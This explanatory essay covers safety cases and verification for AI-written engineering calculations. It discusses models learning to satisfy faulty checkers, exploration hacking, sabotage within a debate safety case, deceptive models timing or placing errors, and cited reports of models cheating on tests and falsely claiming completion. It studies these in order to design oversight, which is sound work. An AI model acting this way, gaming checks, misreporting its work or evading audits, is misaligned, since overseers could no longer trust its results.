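Using some ground truth in training also helps, but it does not make the original checker reliable. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty program with an accurate one for some of the training steps. Doing so every tenth step prevented most of the damage where learning would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required it every second step. In most cases, however, the faulty program's false-accept rate still rose to nearly 100%, as the models learned to satisfy both programs. Although the models' answers had improved, a pass from the faulty program was no longer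 useful evidence that an answer was correct.

Repeated use can also make a held-out check less reliable. Suppose the firm trains 20 versions of its model, each of which gets 10% of beams wrong, and engineers redo 30 calculations from each. Any one version has only a 4% chance of an audit that finds no errors, but there is a 58% chance that at least one of the 20 will have one. If the firm picks that version, it is picking one that passed by luck, and the 3/*n* bound no longer applies. The engineers would have to audit the chosen version again on new beams.

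### Combining signals and updating the checker

Satisfying both a step check and an answer check may be harder for a model than satisfying either one alone. Tiwari and colleagues recommend combining the two, as Palandye and colleagues did with some success in a small experiment. In *ScalePRM*, though, adding the share of correct steps to the overall verdict gave the worst results of four methods, because of the trivial steps. The best method used a step's score only when it agreed with the verdict on the whole solution, and raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 41.1% to 44.0%. Both signals came from the same checker, so they could miss the same errors. The firm could add an answer check that doesn't rely on the checker, such as a program that confirms that the forces at the supports add up to the total load.

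A checker can also learn from the errors that get past it. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained one model to turn correct steps into wrong ones that would fool a checker, while training the checker to catch them. They report that using this checker to guide other models' reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest alternative, and by 5.3 points on unfamiliar kinds of problems. A simple average of the scores in their main comparison gives a gain of only about 2.3 points. They did not test whether the checker would stay reliable if a model trained against it for a long time.

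The method also needs reference solutions, because a program decides whether an altered step is wrong by comparing it with a correct one. The firm has these only for the beams its engineers have worked out. It could start with those beams and add each flaw found in an audit to the checker's training set. After retraining, it would have to measure both error rates again on flaws the checker had not trained on, because a checker that catches one missing wind load may only have memorised that example.

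## Writing the safety argument: from checks to a claim

The engineering firm now has results from several kinds of check, and an overseer must turn them into a claim that others can rely on. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method to 1965, when Britain formally introduced it for nuclear power.

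*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the four components of a safety case as scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope is the system, use and period that the case covers. The objective is what the system must achieve to count as safe enough. For the firm, the scope might be one year's calculations by one version of the model, and the objective might be that fewer than 4% of the accepted calculations are wrong.

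A claim like this is usually too broad to test directly, so the writer keeps splitting it into sub-claims until each can be checked against evidence. The writer then explains why the evidence is enough, and that explanation nearly always relies on an assumption. For example, a checker's 99% score on planted errors supports a claim about real work only if the planted errors resemble the real ones.

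Writers sometimes leave out the argument that links evidence to a claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) sets out an *inability argument*, which holds that a system is safe because it can't do the harmful thing, in this case carry out serious cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports one claim, that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, directly with evidence and doesn't argue why that evidence would be enough.

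A good case also lists its *defeaters*, possible facts that would invalidate a piece of evidence or make it insufficient. One defeater for an audit of the firm's beams would be that the engineers and the model worked from the same mislabelled drawing.

### A safety case based on debate

The most detailed published attempt to argue that an AI system is honest comes from Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They imagine an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours it hands over something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The developers have trained the agent by having two models debate whether its answers are right. The case has four main claims:

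1. Training has taught the agent to debate about as well as it can.
2. An agent that debates this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays below a limit, *ε*, during use, because the developers keep training the agent on debates about its new work.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The second claim is hard to support because nobody has the right answers. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with a hypothetical procedure, *M*, that would write out every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about every line of reasoning. *M* would take too much computation to run, so the safety case needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as *M*, and separate reasons to think that *M*'s answers are mostly true. Buhl and colleagues point out that *M* could still give a wrong answer if an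 argument uses one term in two senses in different places, since each judge sees only the end of one line.

The first claim fails if the agent engaged in *exploration hacking*, which means avoiding some strategies during training so that training could not reinforce them. Nobody has a reliable test for this. One idea is to keep training one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's results don't get worse as its opponent improves, it was probably not exploration hacking.

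The fourth claim depends on the agent making fewer errors than sabotage requires. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with a 1% error rate will make about ten errors. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions, the agent is very unlikely to manage it, even if every error does as much harm as possible. The argument fails if one bad action is enough.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". The sketch is still useful because it separates the parts a proof could settle from those, like exploration hacking, for which researchers don't yet have a method.

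### The firm's argument

The firm's claim is much more modest, and the firm can support it with existing evidence. Suppose all its offices now use one fixed version of the model, which writes 20,000 load calculations in a year. The firm accepts a calculation only if two checkers accept every step. As before, one step in 200 is wrong and each checker misses 10% of wrong steps. Together they accept about 12,450 calculations.

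The claim is that, among the calculations this version wrote this year and both checkers accepted, fewer than 4% give a wrong beam size or a wrong load on a support.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption that links them |
|---|---|---|
| Each checker catches most wrong steps | Each missed 20 of 200 wrong steps that engineers had found | The 200 are typical of the model's wrong steps |
| The second checker catches errors that the first misses | Both missed the same 11 of the 200 | The overlap is the same in this year's work |
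| Fewer than 4% of accepted calculations are wrong | Engineers reworked 1,000 accepted calculations from scratch and found 26 wrong | The 1,000 are a random sample, and the engineers find nearly every error |

The 95% upper bound on the error rate here is about 3.6%, by the same reasoning that gives 3/*n* when an audit finds no errors. The claim would have held with up to 29 errors.

A smaller audit would not have supported the claim. If the engineers had reworked 300 calculations and found eight errors, nearly the same error rate, the bound would have been 4.8%. Even with 1,000 calculations, a firm whose true error rate was 2.6% would have about a one in four chance of finding too many errors to support the claim.

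The statistical evidence for the 4% figure comes from the audit alone. The checkers make the figure achievable, since about 39% of the calculations would contain a wrong step without them. They also provide a prediction to compare with the audit. If 5.5% of wrong steps get past both checkers, about 2.7% of accepted calculations should contain one, close to the 2.6% that the engineers found wrong. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because some wrong steps don't affect the result and a misread drawing can make the result wrong without any invalid step. But if the audit had found 60 errors, the firm would have known that its checkers' record didn't explain all of them.

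### Which link fails when something changes

If the firm drops the audit, the remaining evidence is the prediction that 2.7% of accepted calculations contain a wrong step. Because the prediction is based on only 11 shared misses among 200 steps, the true joint miss rate could be as high as 9%. At that rate, about 4.4% of accepted calculations would contain a wrong step, and the evidence would no longer support the claim. The prediction also leaves out errors in reading the drawings.

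A checker's past accuracy may not carry over to new work either. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of three AI judges grading records of web-browsing agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the records, but only 18% to 48% in the longest. Length may not be the cause, but a judge tested mostly on short records would look far better than it is on long ones. In the paper's partly synthetic test with four agents, correcting each agent's score with the judge's average error rates left biases of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Estimates that used a random human audit had a bias below 0.3 points.

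The assumption that the engineers find nearly every error fails if they see the model's work. A reader can overlook mistakes in a plausible calculation, whereas an engineer who starts from the drawings will miss an error only by independently reaching the same wrong result. Suppose engineers who see the model's work overlook a third of the errors. They would record about 17 errors instead of 26, and the bound would fall to 2.5% only because the audit was less thorough.

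Even if the engineers don't see the model's work, they have to catch at least 90% of the errors for the true bound to stay below 4%. The firm needs evidence that they do, because one verdict per item from a reviewer of unknown reliability generally isn't enough to determine the true accuracy, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* explains. The firm could have a second engineer rework some of the same calculations, and a third settle any differences.

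If the developer retrains the model, the 1,000 audited calculations are no longer a sample of the work the firm wants to vouch for. The checkers' miss rates may also change, especially if training used their verdicts. The old audit remains valid for the beams it covered, but the retrained model needs a new one. In the debate sketch, by contrast, continued training keeps the error rate down. That case relies on the incentives that training creates rather than on a sample of past answers, so it needs evidence that those incentives work.

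The bound is less reliable if the firm updates it every evening and stops as soon as it drops below 4%, because the firm then has many opportunities to stop when the bound is low by chance. Ameur and colleagues simulated audits in which someone recalculated a 95% interval after every case. Every interval contained the true value in only 53.5% of the audits. The firm can avoid this problem by fixing the sample size in advance. It can also use a *confidence sequence*, which is built by running a bet against every possible error rate and ruling out a rate once the bet against it has multiplied its stake twentyfold. The true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being ruled out. In the simulations, 99.5% of these sequences contained the true value throughout, but their final intervals were wider on average.

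The engineers should also sample individual beams at random, not whole buildings. Mistakes in one building tend to have a common cause, so 1,000 beams from 20 buildings would provide much less evidence than the formula assumes.

### Having someone attack the argument

The person who writes a safety case usually wants it to succeed. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They also criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on tests of the finished system. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not just because they pass their tests. The firm's case should therefore also cover how the developer trained the model and whether that training used the checkers' verdicts.

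Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a safety case properly involves gathering evidence throughout development. Greenblatt's objection is strongest when everyone who writes or reads the case supports its conclusion.

Independent review can reduce this danger. The UK's AI Security Institute describes a process in which the writer sends the case to a red team, which looks for faults in it, and then to a decision-maker. Either can send the case back to the writer.

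In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge with each generation of models. According to a Chinese press account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines call for another team member to write a dissent report looking for flaws in the argument. Each senior reviewer can veto the run, and the company must have a plan for pausing training if a new finding could invalidate the case. The firm could similarly stop accepting calculations as soon as the developer changes the model.

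### Claims and the checks that can support them

| Check | What it can support | On what assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, by random audit | An upper bound on the share of wrong answers in the work sampled | The sample is random and the auditors find nearly every error | A new model version, a kind of work outside the sample, or auditors who saw the model's answer |
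| Steps | A particular conclusion follows from its premises | The premises are true and complete, and the checker rarely misses this model's errors | A misread drawing, an omitted load, or training against the checker |
| Formal proof | A precisely stated theorem is true | The formal statement means what people think it means, and the proof-checking software works | A wrong definition, a bug in the software, or a real beam that differs from the mathematical one |
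| Agreement between verifiers | Fewer errors get through than with one verifier | The measured overlap between their errors holds for the new work | A shared blind spot, which limits the benefit however many verifiers agree |
| Consistency | The model seldom makes the mistakes that would break the tested rules | The rules are correct, and flawed work often breaks them | A mistake that recurs in every version of the question, or training the model to be consistent |

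The rows support different kinds of claim, so an overseer should reject an argument that uses evidence for one kind of claim to support another. For example, an audit's error rate does not show that a particular beam is safe.

### Rare and catastrophic errors

An error rate of 3.6% would mean that about 450 of the 12,450 calculations were wrong. The rate counts every error equally, whether it leaves an office beam slightly undersized or causes a stadium roof to collapse.

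Audits also tend to miss rare errors. If one accepted calculation in 10,000 has a fatal flaw, a random audit of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. To show that such flaws occur in no more than one in 10,000 calculations, engineers would have to rework about 30,000 without finding a fatal flaw, which is more than the model writes in a year.

The firm can address this with a separate claim about the dangerous cases. Engineers could identify every beam whose failure might bring down a building and rework all of them, so that the claim about those beams doesn't depend on sampling. They could also design the structure so that no single beam is critical. The second approach resembles the fourth claim in the debate sketch, where the developers restrict what the agent can do so that a few errors can't cause a disaster.

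Buhl and colleagues accept that such restrictions probably won't be possible for the most dangerous uses of superhuman systems. For those, they suggest having the agent generate many candidate actions and using debate to judge them before it carries any out. They are far from confident that this would work.

### Deliberate deception

A random audit provides some protection against deliberate errors. If the engineers choose the sample after the model has finished its work, the model can't predict which calculations they will redo. The 3.6% bound then covers all wrong results in that year's work, whether accidental or deliberate.

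But a deceptive model could make only a few errors and place them where they do the most harm. It could also behave well all year and then stop when the firm gives it a more important building. An audit of ordinary work would find nothing unusual in either case, so a low error rate isn't evidence of good intentions.

Models already give false accounts of their work in some conditions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of concerning behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) notes that the behaviour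 included hiding errors. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model's mistakes are always innocent, though none of this proves that the models had long-term plans.

A claim about motives therefore needs other evidence. Researchers have proposed using the training data to search for hidden objectives, examining the model's internal activations, and reading its traces where tests have shown them to be monitorable. The debate sketch adds evidence that the model did not hold back during training. None of these methods yet provides a bound comparable to the 3.6%. A cautious writer can instead assume that every remaining error is hostile, as Buhl and colleagues do in their fourth claim.

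### Whether ground truth is indispensable

The case for requiring some ground truth is strongest when the claim contains a number. Ameur and colleagues tested a method that estimates a success rate from three AI judges without any human labels. When the judges' errors were independent, the estimates were off by an average of 0.85 percentage points. As the errors became more alike, this rose to 3.4 points, nearly as large as the 4% in the firm's claim. With human labels for a random 10% of cases, the average error stayed below 1 point. It was impossible to tell from the judges' verdicts how dependent their errors were, so Ameur and colleagues recommend a human audit as the default and a panel of judges only as a supplement.

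More AI verdicts can't make up for having too few human labels, and *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this shortage can matter. Its method certifies that a model's failure rate is below a threshold, using a small set of human labels and a large set of verdicts from an AI judge. It calculates, from the judge's error rates, what share of answers the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly at the threshold. It certifies the model only if the judge flags clearly fewer, and the required gap depends partly on how precisely the human labels determine those error rates.

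Suppose the firm has a third model judge 10,000 of the accepted calculations, and this judge flags 80% of wrong ones and 10% of sound ones. At the threshold error rate of 4%, it would flag 12.8% of the calculations. If the firm estimates the judge's two rates from 1,000 human-labelled calculations, Feng and colleagues' formula supports the claim only if the judge flags less than about 11.1%, which corresponds to an estimated error rate of 1.6%. The engineers' audit supports the claim at any estimated error rate up to 2.9%, so the same 1,000 labels are more useful without the judge's verdicts. The verdicts can help if the judge is better or the threshold is higher.

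Ameur and colleagues combine the two sources in a way that stays reliable even if the AI predictions are poor. Suppose a model predicts 300 errors among the 12,450 accepted calculations, and engineers rework a random tenth. The predictions for that tenth add up to 30 errors, but the engineers find 35. Five extra errors in a tenth of the calculations imply about 50 in the whole set, so the estimate becomes 350. The estimate is less uncertain when the predictions are good.

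All of this requires somebody who can find the right answer, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody will be able to do that for the alignment of very advanced AI. Developers can't safely test a possibly dangerous system by putting it in a position to do serious harm, and people may be unable to follow the arguments that it is safe. Evidence will have to come from *proxies*, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what these imply about the system itself, and that judgment can't be checked against a known right answer either.

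Combining such evidence is also difficult. Ten studies might each suggest that a system is safe, but if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the overall assessment would then be overconfident even if no individual study contained a mistake.

One possible way forward is to train a system on tasks that people can judge and rely on its good performance carrying over to tasks they can't. Another is to use methods such as debate to split a hard judgment into easier ones. The first requires a way to predict when performance carries over, and the second requires a way to combine many uncertain and related judgments. Researchers have solved neither problem.

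They can still use ground truth to test the methods. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and on finished research projects whose results the model has not seen. Non-experts would reach a verdict through debate or another method, and researchers would compare it with the known answer. The firm could do something similar by having junior staff use the checkers to judge beams that its senior engineers have already worked out.

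This reply limits the case for ground truth but does not refute it. Indirect evidence may be all there is for a task beyond human ability, and it can justify more or less confidence in a system. But a claim such as "fewer than 4%, with 95% confidence" would then depend on the assumption that a method that works on checkable tasks also works on uncheckable ones. A safety case for such a task should state that assumption and not present an error rate measured on checkable tasks as if it applied to uncheckable ones.
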